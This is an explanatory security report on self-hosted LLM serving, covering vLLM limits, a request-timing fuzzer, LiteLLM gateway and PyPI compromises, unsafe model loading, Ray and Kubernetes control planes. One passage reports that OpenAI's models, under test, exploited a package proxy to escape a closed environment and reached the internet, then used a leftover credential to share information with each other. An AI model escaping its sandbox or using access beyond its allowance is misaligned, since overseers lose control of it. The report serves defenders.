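A small file can expand enormously when a program unpacks it. The worst case in vLLM's documentation involves embeddings, the arrays of numbers that a model computes from text or pictures. Clients can send precomputed embeddings in a compact format that includes the array's full size, so a message of a few hundred bytes can specify an array of hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM now checks the specified size against a limit before reserving any memory.

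| What a client sends or requests | vLLM's default limit |
|---|---|
| One media file fetched from a link | 256 MB |
| One decoded image | About 179 million pixels (roughly 680 MB in memory) |
| One compressed audio file | 25 MB |
| One decoded audio file | 600 seconds and 256 MiB |
| One set of embeddings | 2 GiB |
| Separate answers to one prompt | 16,384 |

Audio has a memory limit as well as a duration limit because a file labeled with the wrong sampling rate can appear shorter than it is.

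The limits stop a single extreme request from crashing the server, but a public service needs tighter ones. Fifty images of the largest permitted size would take up about 34 GB if the server decoded them at once. The limit of 16,384 answers is high even for a researcher who wants many samples, and vLLM's developers suggest 64 or 128 for public servers. An operator can also turn off any media limit by setting it to zero.

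### Valid requests that harm other users

Size limits don't help when every request is within them. Zhao and colleagues found flaws in vLLM and SGLang by sending overlapping requests that were each within such limits.

Fuzzing normally means feeding a program many malformed inputs until it fails. The researchers' tool, GRIEF, instead varies timetables of requests, cancellations and disconnections, and combines parts of different ones. It keeps the timetables that put the server under unusual strain and varies them further.

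Wrong answers are hard to recognize because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. GRIEF therefore repeats a suspicious timetable with random choice turned off and finds the first token at which the two answers differ. If the original token was nearly as probable as the new one, GRIEF treats the difference as numerical noise. If it was much less probable, the engine has probably mixed something up.

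The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine, using a small model with half a billion parameters. They list seven failures to keep requests apart (all confirmed by the engines' developers), four severe slowdowns and two crashes. These add up to 13, but the researchers report a total of 15 and don't explain the difference.

Three follow-up experiments measured the damage. In the first, eight simulated users shared a vLLM server and normally waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. One attacker then sent the same permitted request repeatedly, one at a time. During the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the users' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error, and speeds returned to normal when the attacker stopped.

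The second experiment used a larger model, with eight billion parameters, and math problems with known answers. Each problem got the same answer whether it ran alone or beside a harmless request, but some answers changed when the problem ran beside a request that triggered the flaw. The wrong answers were fluent and well formatted, so a user would have had little reason to doubt them. When the researchers replaced the attacker's text with unrelated text, each affected user got exactly the same wrong answer as before. An attacker could therefore corrupt other users' answers but apparently not control their content.

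In the third case, GRIEF took about two minutes to find a timetable of 53 events, each acceptable alone, that crashed a fresh SGLang server in roughly ten seconds. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the logs just before it looked normal.

These experiments used small models on a single GPU and don't show how often such failures would occur in a large service. Heavy traffic from other customers might disturb an attacker's timing, or it might produce the harmful combinations by chance.

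### A gateway with everybody's keys

Many companies use models from several providers and connect their applications to them through a gateway. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, gives applications one interface to more than 100 providers. It stores the company's key for each provider, adds the right one to each request, and tracks spending. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that LiteLLM runs in about a third of the cloud environments that Wiz sees.

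This makes a gateway convenient to manage but also a very attractive target. An attacker who takes over the gateway can get the keys to every provider and read every prompt and answer that passes through, whereas taking over a single application gives them that application's data and perhaps one key. The gateway may also have access to internal databases and code repositories, which models use as tools. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* demonstrates that a captured gateway can also insert tool calls into a model's answers, and a coding agent such as Claude Code may carry them out on a programmer's machine.

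Some operators leave the gateway open. Wiz's researchers tested 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default administrator key or required no login. If an operator hadn't configured a login, LiteLLM treated every visitor as an administrator. Administrators could submit code for custom safety filters, and the server ran it with full privileges, so an outsider could take over the server as well as the gateway on these machines. LiteLLM's developers have since fixed both problems. Administrators can still make the gateway forward requests to any address, including the cloud's metadata service, because the developers don't consider this a vulnerability.

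*Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) summarizes two more flaws, which Check Point researchers described in October 2026. The first, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check that let any account holder change the gateway's configuration and eventually run code on it. The second, CVE-2026-59823, was an SSRF flaw that let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests, with the providers' keys attached. PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)* lists version 1.83.0 as the fix for the first flaw, but operators need 1.83.9 to fix both.

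Both of Check Point's flaws required an account, but a large company may give gateway accounts to hundreds of employees and programs, and an attacker needs only one. A flaw elsewhere can also remove the requirement. *When the AI Gateway Becomes the Blast Radius* describes how the security company Horizon3.ai combined an older command injection flaw in LiteLLM, which required a login, with the flaw in Starlette to execute code remotely without an account.

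Attackers have exploited several of LiteLLM's flaws. The table shows which public lists had recorded the exploitation by early December 2026. In an injection flaw, a program makes an attacker's text part of a command.

| Flaw | Class | Listed as exploited by |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | Database injection in the API key check | CISA, since May |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection | CISA, since June |
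| CVE-2026-59822 | Login bypass on connections to tools | CISA, since September |
| CVE-2026-136535 | Command injection, login required | VulnCheck, since November 26 |
| CVE-2026-37004 | Injection through text templates | VulnCheck, since November 26 |
| CVE-2026-145672 | File reading without a login | No list |

The evidence of attacks is strongest for the flaws in CISA's catalog. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers used the database injection within days of its publication. Wiz's decoy servers recorded attacks through the login bypass. For the command injection, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* relies on CISA's listing.

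Only VulnCheck lists the two November flaws. Torres (2026), in *3 flaws exploited*, notes that VulnCheck cites public reports of attacks and that neither CISA's catalog nor its EU counterpart includes the flaws. Torres has not independently confirmed the attacks. Even so, attackers had already targeted LiteLLM three times that year, so operators have little reason to wait for CISA to list the flaws before updating.

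The last flaw in the table became public on December 6. It lets anyone who can reach the gateway read files from it, and OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10…* (2026) gives it a CVSS score of 10.0. OffSeq found no public attack code that day, and fixes were already available for four release series. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers also published malicious copies of the package in October. Users would have faced that danger even if LiteLLM's own code had no flaws.

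### What a proxy can and cannot stop

The usual defense is the kind of reverse proxy that vLLM's developers recommend. It forwards only requests for a short list of permitted paths, checks each client's login, and limits the number and size of each client's requests.

This closes most of the gaps in the login. Outsiders can no longer reach the paths that vLLM's key doesn't cover, or the Ollama functions that let strangers add models, unless those are on the list. A separate login at the proxy would probably also have protected vLLM's users from the bypass that X41 found, but the operator has to add that login. According to Cornelißen, the example in Ollama's documentation for nginx, a popular proxy, forwards requests without requiring a password.

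The list of allowed paths doesn't protect against harmful content in a permitted request. A chat message with a link to a malicious video looks like any other chat message and is small enough to pass every size limit. The engine then downloads the video itself, so the file may never go through the proxy. Operators can have the proxy reject links to unknown sites, but they still need to update the decoders and restrict where the engine can connect.

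Rate limits have a similar weakness because they usually count requests. The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' slowdown experiment sent one request at a time and would have stayed under many such limits. Limiting each customer's GPU time might catch some such abuse, but it would do little against the requests that corrupted other users' answers. An operator can prevent that corruption only by running a corrected engine or giving each customer a separate one.

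A proxy also adds another program that reads input from strangers. If it interprets a request differently from the engine behind it, a forbidden path can look like a permitted one, a class of flaw that affected Starlette. Simple proxies are safer in this respect than AI gateways, which run custom code, store keys and connect to tools. An operator who needs such a gateway can put a plain proxy in front of it and keep the gateway off the public internet.

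## What risks arrive with packages, model files and datasets?

A proxy can check the requests that users send, but operators also download packages, model files and datasets, often onto machines that hold cloud keys. A package may contain an accidental flaw or malicious code planted by an attacker. A model file or dataset may carry code that runs when a program opens it. Operators should install fixes for accidental flaws quickly, but poisoned packages spread fastest among people who install every new release immediately.

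### Honest mistakes in other people's code

A dependency is a package that a program needs in order to run, and it usually has dependencies of its own. The video flaw in vLLM reached users through a decoder two levels down the dependency chain.

Flaws in an engine also affect products built on it. In June 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-41523, a flaw in how the engine loads models. NVD lists Red Hat's AI Inference Server and two other Red Hat products as affected, because they include vLLM. Customers of those products needed an update from Red Hat, and links to Red Hat's updates appeared in the record on July 7, 15 days after the flaw became public.

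A flaw in a widely used component can force many vendors to issue updates at once. On November 2, JFrog updated two release series of Artifactory, its package server, to replace flawed third-party components. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* lists four CVEs, covering an HTTP/2 component and software for Go, Python and Java. An operator who searched only for flaws in Artifactory's own code would have missed all four.

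### How attackers poisoned LiteLLM

Most Python programs get their dependencies from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository. Anyone who holds a project's publishing credentials can upload a new version, and many machines install it automatically. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM this way. LiteLLM is the gateway that holds companies' keys to many AI providers.

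LiteLLM lost its credentials through a security tool, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The company's build system, which tests and publishes each release, ran a scanner called Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, and attackers had compromised Trivy. All the build steps shared one environment, which stored the passwords for publishing to PyPI and two container registries as long-lived settings. The company's leaders believe that the compromised scanner read them there.

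The attackers then uploaded their versions straight to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so a customer who reviewed that code would have found nothing wrong.

The first bad version, 1.82.7, had malware hidden in the gateway program. The second, 1.82.8, added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the malware could run even if nobody used LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's.

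LiteLLM reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration fits the download count better, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, while PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate for all versions at about 1,700 a minute.

The attack affected people who installed or updated LiteLLM during that time without specifying a version. It also affected projects that didn't install LiteLLM directly but used another package that depended on it, such as a framework for building AI agents. It did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or users of its official container image, which had fixed versions of its dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version. The number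 of victims is unknown, because one automated build system can download a package many times a day.

The LiteLLM compromise was part of a longer campaign. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces it from Trivy on March 19 to packages on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, then to the security company Checkmarx, LiteLLM and, on March 27, the telnyx package. Credentials stolen from one project can let attackers publish malware in the next. Australian police have since charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group that investigators linked to the campaign.

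### The second LiteLLM attack

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build system, replaced its long-lived PyPI password with short-lived credentials and began signing its container images. Attackers still published another malicious version on October 21, this time through the company's own release process.

In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that someone at the company had put in a public code repository in May. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organization. The attacker used that token to steal the tokens of two engineers.

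The attacker first tried and failed to get a change to the release process approved in the normal way. The owner's token then allowed the attacker to switch off the restrictions and point the process at malicious code. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could release a version together. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The strict rule might not have helped, since the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it too.

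The package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and the container images stayed up for almost an hour longer. Unlike the March attack, this one exposed users of the official image. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run. By late October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through the package.

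The malware again ran whenever Python started, as Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) show in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. Packages from large, well-known publishers can also be compromised. A month later, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes malware that looked for credentials to Microsoft's Azure cloud and to build systems.

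### Code inside model files

For years, developers commonly shared PyTorch models as pickle files. Loading one carries the same danger as unpickling a message from another node. By default, newer versions of PyTorch allow only a short list of functions when loading weights, but a program can turn this restriction off.

Safetensors is a format designed to prevent model files from running code when they are loaded. A safetensors file opens with a JSON header that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest is raw numbers, which the loader copies into memory. Neither part can carry instructions to run. A programming error in the loader could still create a vulnerability, and someone may have altered the numbers to change the model's behavior.

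A downloaded model includes weights, a configuration file that describes such things as the number of layers, and sometimes Python code for a design that standard libraries don't support. Hugging Face, whose public store holds more than a million models, makes Transformers, a widely used library for loading models. The library has an option called trust_remote_code that lets a model's own code run. Two flaws that became public in 2026 showed that loading a model can be unsafe even with this option off, though many organizations leave it off and treat loading as safe.

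SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes CVE-2026-4372, which researchers at Pluto Security found. A value in a model's configuration file could make Transformers run an attacker's code without warning the user, even with trust_remote_code off. Hugging Face's fix keeps such values from reaching the vulnerable code. It also requires the user's consent before Transformers loads GPU code from outside sources.

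Pluto estimates that people downloaded vulnerable versions 232 million times in six months. This overstates the exposure, since the flaw worked only where an add-on called kernels was installed. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto's range starts at 4.56.0. Pluto's range is probably more accurate, because its researchers traced the flaw to that release.

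In the other case, Transformers read a security setting from the untrusted model's own configuration file. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), when a user loaded a LightGlue model with trust_remote_code off, the library read a second value for that option from the file and applied it when loading a component inside the model. An attacker could therefore turn the option on in the file and have the model run code.

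vLLM's CVE-2026-41523 was a mistake in how the developers wrote a check. A model's configuration names an activation function, a small piece of arithmetic applied between layers, and vLLM checked the name before loading the function. The developers had written the check as an assert, a Python statement meant for catching programming errors during testing. Python skips all asserts when it runs in optimized mode. On a server in that mode the check disappeared, and a malicious model could run code. Optimized mode is not Python's default, so the flaw probably affected a minority of servers.

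| Flaw | CVSS score | Affected versions | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | 7.8 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | The kernels add-on is installed |
| CVE-2026-5241 | 7.7 | Transformers 5.2.0 | The model is of the LightGlue type |
| CVE-2026-41523 | 7.5 | vLLM before 0.22.0 | Python runs in optimized mode |

Safetensors would not have prevented any of these flaws, because the attacker's input was in the configuration file. An operator also can't determine whether a given server is exposed by scanning version numbers alone, because exposure depends on the conditions in the table.

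Converting an old model to a safer format can be dangerous too. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a conversion function in Transformers that ran text from the model file as Python code. The vendor rejected the report in November 2025, and Zero Day Initiative published the flaw the next month without a fix.

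### A pinned model that still changes

Pinning means specifying the exact version of something that a program should use. Publishers can change a model on Hugging Face at any time, and the site keeps each earlier version as a revision with its own identifier. A careful operator reviews one revision and configures vLLM to load only that one.

Before version 0.22.0, vLLM did not apply the pin to everything it loaded. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) lists parts that could still come from the newest revision, including Python code, image processors, some additional weights and models in GGUF, a file format common on personal computers. Suppose a company reviewed and pinned a model in March, and in June somebody took over the publisher's account and replaced the image processor. The next time the server restarted, vLLM could load the reviewed weights with the new processor, even though the company's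 own settings had not changed.

The flaw scores only 6.5, partly because an attacker first needs control of the model's repository. It matters more to operators who pinned a revision, since they had reason to think the model could not change. Besides updating vLLM, they can download a reviewed model once, store the whole folder, and start the engine from that copy with no connection to Hugging Face.

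### Datasets that carry code

A dataset stored as plain text or numbers can't run code by itself, but datasets can also contain pickled objects, templates that a program evaluates, or scripts that prepare the data. Hugging Face's dataset library used to run such scripts and dropped support for them in 2025. Datasets can still be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's own systems through a malicious dataset.

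Operators tend to load datasets on testing and training machines, which they may guard less carefully than the servers that handle customer requests. If these machines hold keys to the storage that holds the production weights, an attacker can gain as much by compromising them as by compromising the servers.

### Package proxies

Many companies run a package proxy so that their servers do not download directly from PyPI. The proxy fetches packages from public stores, keeps copies and passes them to internal machines. Artifactory, one such product, can also handle Hugging Face models. Internal machines install what the proxy sends them, and the firewall allows the proxy to connect to the internet. An attacker who takes over the proxy may therefore be able to send malicious packages to internal machines and connect to outside servers.

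In July 2026, OpenAI's models used a package proxy to get out of a closed research environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities. The proxy was one of the few permitted connections to the outside. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the models found previously unknown flaws in the self-hosted Artifactory server and used them to reach the internet. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release with JFrog's fixes lists eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff.

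JFrog updated the servers it runs for cloud customers, while companies with their own servers had to install the fix themselves. OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. The models had already left the environment by then, although JFrog presents the quick repair as a success.

Companies that updated in July needed to update again later. In September, JFrog disabled remote plugin installation by default. In October, it fixed several more high-severity flaws and withheld the details to give customers time to update.

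Permissions on a proxy deserve as much attention as updates. JFrog reports that OpenAI's agents found a leftover credential for uploading files and used the server to share information with each other. A machine that only installs packages does not need permission to upload them. But these limits work only if the proxy enforces them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026) describes an Artifactory flaw with a severity score of 8.1, in which the server checked who had issued an access token but not what the token allowed.

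### Lock files, waiting periods and mirrors

A lock file records the exact version of every package that a program uses. A good one also records a hash of each package, a short code computed from the package's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The installer recomputes the hash and rejects any package that doesn't match.

A version number alone is weaker, because a release can contain several files and its publisher could add more later. An attacker with stolen credentials could have added a malicious file to a release that people had trusted for years. PyPI closed this gap in July 2026 by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026). Its staff knew of no attack that had exploited the gap.

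Lock files with hashes would have protected anyone who did not update LiteLLM during the March attack. They don't protect someone who creates or refreshes the lock file while the malicious version is available, because the file then records the hash of the malware. They also cover only what the operator lists. LiteLLM's developers, for example, had pinned the dependencies of their container image but overlooked the scanner in their build system.

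A waiting period reduces the risk of updating to a malicious release. PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore packages less than, for example, three days old. The malicious LiteLLM and telnyx versions were all removed from PyPI within four hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out. This is strong evidence for a measure that takes little effort, although it comes from attacks that people noticed quickly. Malware that went undetected for a week would pass a three-day wait. The delay also protects users only if someone else examines new releases early. In March, PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload.

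Waiting also delays fixes, which is a serious drawback for a program like LiteLLM, whose flaws attackers exploited several times in 2026. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that propose updates, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default, which is sensible if the fix addresses a published flaw. An operator who needs a fix early can check that version, install it, and keep the waiting period for everything else.

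An internal mirror stores copies of approved packages, so production machines never contact a public store. The mirror needs its own approval step or waiting period. If it fetches any new release on request, it will pass on a poisoned version just as PyPI would, and it may keep serving that version after PyPI has deleted it.

### Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file. A provenance record also shows where the file came from, such as its code repository and build process. PyPI can publish these records for projects that use Trusted Publishers. This system gives the build process a credential that soon expires, so there is no lasting password for a compromised scanner to steal.

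Provenance records would have exposed an attack like the one in March, because packages uploaded by hand would have lacked the usual record. They offered little protection in October, because LiteLLM's own release process built and signed the malicious version, so its signature and origin were valid. Publishers can also sign model files, with the same limitation. A signature can show that nobody has changed a model since its release, but a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious model.

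A software bill of materials lists all the components in a product and their versions. It is mainly useful after somebody discovers a flaw or a poisoned release, when operators need to know which of their systems contain it. In March, LiteLLM published scripts that searched companies' build logs for the two bad versions. A company with complete and current lists could have found most copies much faster.

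The lists are often incomplete because the tools that generate them can miss a library bundled inside another package, as FFmpeg was inside OpenCV. A list of a product's contents also omits the tools used to build it, so LiteLLM's list would not have included Trivy. Operators have to record separately which model revision a server has loaded, because an ordinary list doesn't include it.

### Scanning and isolated loading

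Scanners look for known malware in packages and for suspicious function calls in pickle files. They catch careless attacks, but an attacker can test a file against a public scanner until it passes. The security news site SecuritySenses reports that JFrog researchers found three critical flaws in PickleScan, a model-file scanner, that let malicious models through. Because scanners open untrusted files, they should run without access to anything valuable, such as the passwords for publishing software that LiteLLM gave its scanner.

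Operators can first load any outside model or dataset on a separate machine with no cloud keys, no route to the internal network and no outgoing connections once the download is complete. Malicious code in the files would then have no keys to steal and no way to send data out. On the same machine, operators can convert pickled weights to safetensors and review the configuration file, then copy only the converted weights and reviewed settings to production.

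This method does not depend on recognizing an attack, so it works against flaws that nobody has reported yet. But it takes time for every new model, and some models can't run without their own Python code, which someone has to read. Malicious code may also do nothing during the test if it waits for a particular date or checks for a production server. The production engine should therefore also hold as few credentials as possible, even when it loads a model that has passed the test.

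## How are control planes taken over, and how are they isolated?

An intruder who gets in through a model file or a worker's open port usually controls one process on one machine. The control plane starts programs on every machine and decides what they may do, so taking it over gives an intruder much more power. Doing so often requires no clever technique. In two well-documented campaigns against AI clusters, attackers found a control interface that anyone could reach and sent it ordinary commands.

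### Ray's job interface

vLLM can use Ray to run one model on several nodes. Ray usually receives its work through its Jobs API. According to Ray's documentation, each submission consists of a command to run and a description of the files and packages it needs. A user can submit a job from a laptop outside the cluster, and the job keeps running if the laptop disconnects.

Ray offers the Jobs API alongside its dashboard, a web page for watching the cluster's work. Until late 2025, neither had a login. In Ray's security guide, the developers warn that anyone who can connect to these services can run any code on the cluster. Ray doesn't differentiate, they write, "between a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit is malware that hides itself, and S3 is Amazon's storage service.)

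In late 2023, Bishop Fox, Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing permission check on the Jobs API and had a severity score of 9.8.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why the company considered this neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray is designed to run other people's code on remote machines, so its security boundary lies outside the cluster. One of the four flaws Anyscale fixed let a malformed web address make the dashboard run code. The company pointed out that anyone able to send that address could have made the dashboard run the same code without the flaw.

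Anyscale had also avoided adding a login because it feared that users would rely on the login too much and neglect the security of their networks. It conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add one as an extra layer of security.

The argument is consistent, but it depends on operators keeping strangers out of the cluster, and Ray's own instructions made that less likely. Oligo Security found that Ray's Kubernetes guide and KubeRay, which manages Ray clusters on Kubernetes, encouraged people to open the dashboard on every network interface. LMCache's Kubernetes example later had the same flaw.

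The dispute also hid the flaw from operators. The CVE Program marks an entry as "disputed" without deciding who is right, and many scanning tools omit such entries. Google's OSV database did not list the flaw when Oligo checked. Even operators who knew about it had no fixed version to install. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still carries the "disputed" label beside Anyscale's position.

### The ShadowRay campaigns

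In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been using the open Jobs API for at least seven months. The oldest trace dated from September 5, 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many nodes. Most contained cryptocurrency miners or connections that gave the attackers a remote command line. The job histories, which anyone could read through the dashboard, included commands that had copied password files. Oligo also found database passwords, SSH keys and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack on the machines. It doesn't show that the attackers used all of these credentials, but anyone with one of the Hugging Face tokens could have replaced a company's published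 models.

Oligo estimated that the computing power available to the attackers might have been worth almost a billion dollars. Oligo based this on rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for the most expensive machines, so the estimate doesn't measure what the victims lost.

Oligo's researchers found a KubeRay program with administrator rights in Kubernetes. An intruder who took it over could have moved from a Ray cluster to everything else Kubernetes managed there.

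A different group used the same opening in 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how attackers calling themselves IronErn440 requested a list of Ray's working nodes and then scheduled a malicious job on each one. They needed no further flaw to spread, because Ray is built to distribute jobs. When a job failed, they used Ray's error messages to correct the next attempt.

The attackers also tried to avoid detection. They used about 60% of a cluster's processors and disguised their programs as parts of the operating system. On one cluster of NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the dashboard showed no GPU use while a hidden miner ran on them. Compromised machines checked every 15 minutes for new instructions, which the group kept on GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed the account on November 5, and five days later the attackers were operating from GitHub. When GitHub took down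 their repository on November 17, the attackers opened another the same day.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. They confirmed only that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised, gave no number, and noted that some were decoys set up by researchers. The 230,000 figure is easy to mistake for a count of compromised servers. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, for example, mentions the exposed servers and the compromised systems in one sentence and gives a number only for the exposed ones.

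The count of exposed servers is uncertain. The researchers describe growth from "a few thousand" to more than 200,000, but in a caption they call this a tenfold increase, which would require a starting point of about 20,000. The growth may also include decoys that people set up after the first campaign. The evidence supports a figure of hundreds of compromised clusters in the first campaign, but the number in the second is unknown.

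### A browser as the way in

Anyscale's argument depends on attackers being unable to reach a cluster on a private network or on a developer's own laptop. CVE-2025-62593 let them in through the developer's web browser. A developer running Ray only had to visit a malicious site or load a malicious advertisement, and the page could then send commands to Ray through DNS rebinding, the method that also exposed Ollama in NVIDIA's NemoClaw setup.

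Ray tried to block this by rejecting requests whose User-Agent, a line of text identifying the program, looked like a browser's. But INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) notes that the web standard allows a page to change this line, and that the defense failed in Firefox and Safari. The same method could reach Ray on nearby machines, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), which gives the vulnerability a severity score of 9.4.

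Ray's developers treated this flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it in version 2.52.0 in November 2025. The Next Web reports that CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on August 17, 2026, and gave federal agencies three days to act. *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報*, a weekly list from Taiwan's computer emergency team, TWCERT/CC, confirms the addition. CISA doesn't publish details of attacks, so the listing doesn't show whether the attacks hit individual laptops or larger clusters.

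### Ray adds a login

Version 2.52.0 also added the login that Anyscale had promised two years earlier, but left it off by default. The security company VulnCheck registered that default as a separate flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the CVE Program rejected the entry within a week because the default was not a vulnerability under the vendor's security model and the earlier CVE already covered the problem.

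Ray has since changed the default. According to its documentation, version 2.59 turns authentication on when a program starts a new local cluster. A head node that an operator starts by hand still runs without authentication if no token is available, though it prints a warning. Ray's development documentation lists 2.61 as the first version in which every cluster requires a token unless the operator disables the check.

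All nodes and users of a Ray cluster share a single secret token. Requiring it would have kept out the ShadowRay attackers, who had no credentials. It does much less against someone who has taken over a worker, because the worker has the token too. Ray's tokens don't expire, are stored unencrypted in a file, and are sent over the network in plaintext unless the operator adds encryption. Token authentication also doesn't separate one user's jobs from another's.

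On Kubernetes, operators can link Ray's login to Kubernetes' own permissions. Ray's instructions describe how to grant each user access to a particular Ray cluster. An administrator can then remove one person's access without replacing everyone's token.

### One account, a whole Kubernetes cluster

Kubernetes has had logins and detailed permissions for years, so attackers more often look for an account with too many of them.

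When someone sends a command to the Kubernetes API server, the server identifies the sender and then checks whether one of the sender's roles allows the action. Commands that create or change something also pass through admission control, a set of checks that can reject or alter them. An operator might use it to refuse any container that would have full access to its node. The API server then records the result in the cluster's database, etcd, and the agents on the nodes carry it out.

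An attacker who reaches another part of the control plane may not have to pass these checks. Writing directly to etcd bypasses all of them. Reading etcd reveals the cluster's Secrets, the records in which Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys, because by default Kubernetes encodes them but doesn't encrypt them. Each node also runs an agent, the kubelet, whose interface lets an authorized caller run commands in that node's containers. Admission control doesn't examine requests that only read data, so only roles can stop an attacker with a valid account from reading Secrets through the API server.

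Programs also use accounts, which are called service accounts in Kubernetes. By default, Kubernetes places an account's token inside every container that uses the account. The default account can do very little, but developers often give a program broad rights because they don't know exactly which ones it needs.

*PCPJack* (2026) describes a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, which SentinelLABS found in April 2026. When the worm lands in a container, it looks for a service account token and uses it to list the cluster's other containers and run commands in them. It also tries to read Secrets through the API server, which can succeed even if the account has no right to run commands in other containers. In a cluster that serves models, those Secrets may include the key to the storage that holds the weights.

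CVE-2025-1974 could let an attacker gain access to a powerful account without first stealing a token. The flaw was in ingress-nginx, a widely used program that routes web traffic into a Kubernetes cluster. Teams write routing rules for their services, and a faulty rule can take down everybody's traffic, so ingress-nginx included an admission check. The API server sent each proposed rule to this check, which built a configuration file from the rule and tested it.

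The ingress-nginx check did not verify that a request came from the API server, and it did not neutralize dangerous text in the proposed rule. Anyone on the cluster's internal network could therefore make it run code during the test. That code ran with ingress-nginx's service account, which by default could read every Secret in the cluster. An attacker in one ordinary container, with no credentials, could collect the passwords and keys stored in those Secrets and, in most clusters, use them to take full control.

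Ingress-nginx had this broad permission because it needs each service's private key to handle encrypted web traffic, and teams store those keys as Secrets in their own parts of the cluster. An operator could restrict the controller to a few teams' Secrets but then had to run several copies of it.

Researchers at Wiz disclosed the ingress-nginx flaw in March 2025. It had a severity score of 9.8 and was fixed in versions 1.11.5 and 1.12.1. Wiz estimated that 43% of cloud environments were vulnerable. It also found more than 6,500 clusters whose admission check was open to the internet, where an attacker could exploit the flaw without first controlling a container in the cluster. Kubernetes' maintainers ended support for ingress-nginx in March 2026, so operators who still run it will get no fixes for new flaws.

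Clusters that serve models tend to run many helper programs that install GPU drivers, start Ray clusters or adjust capacity. Each has a service account, and the most powerful account matters more to an attacker than the average one. Some of these programs need few permissions; Red Hat's endpoint picker, for example, has read-only access.

### Commands to the engine itself

An attacker can control the model without controlling the cluster, because vLLM accepts some control commands on the port that serves users, without an API key. These include commands to pause generation, update the weights, cancel requests in progress and change the engine's scale. A single pause request can stop generation for every user.

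The weight commands exist for reinforcement learning, in which a training program repeatedly sends new weights to a running engine. A chat service that never retrains its model does not need them, but they are exposed on its public port unless something in front of the engine blocks them.

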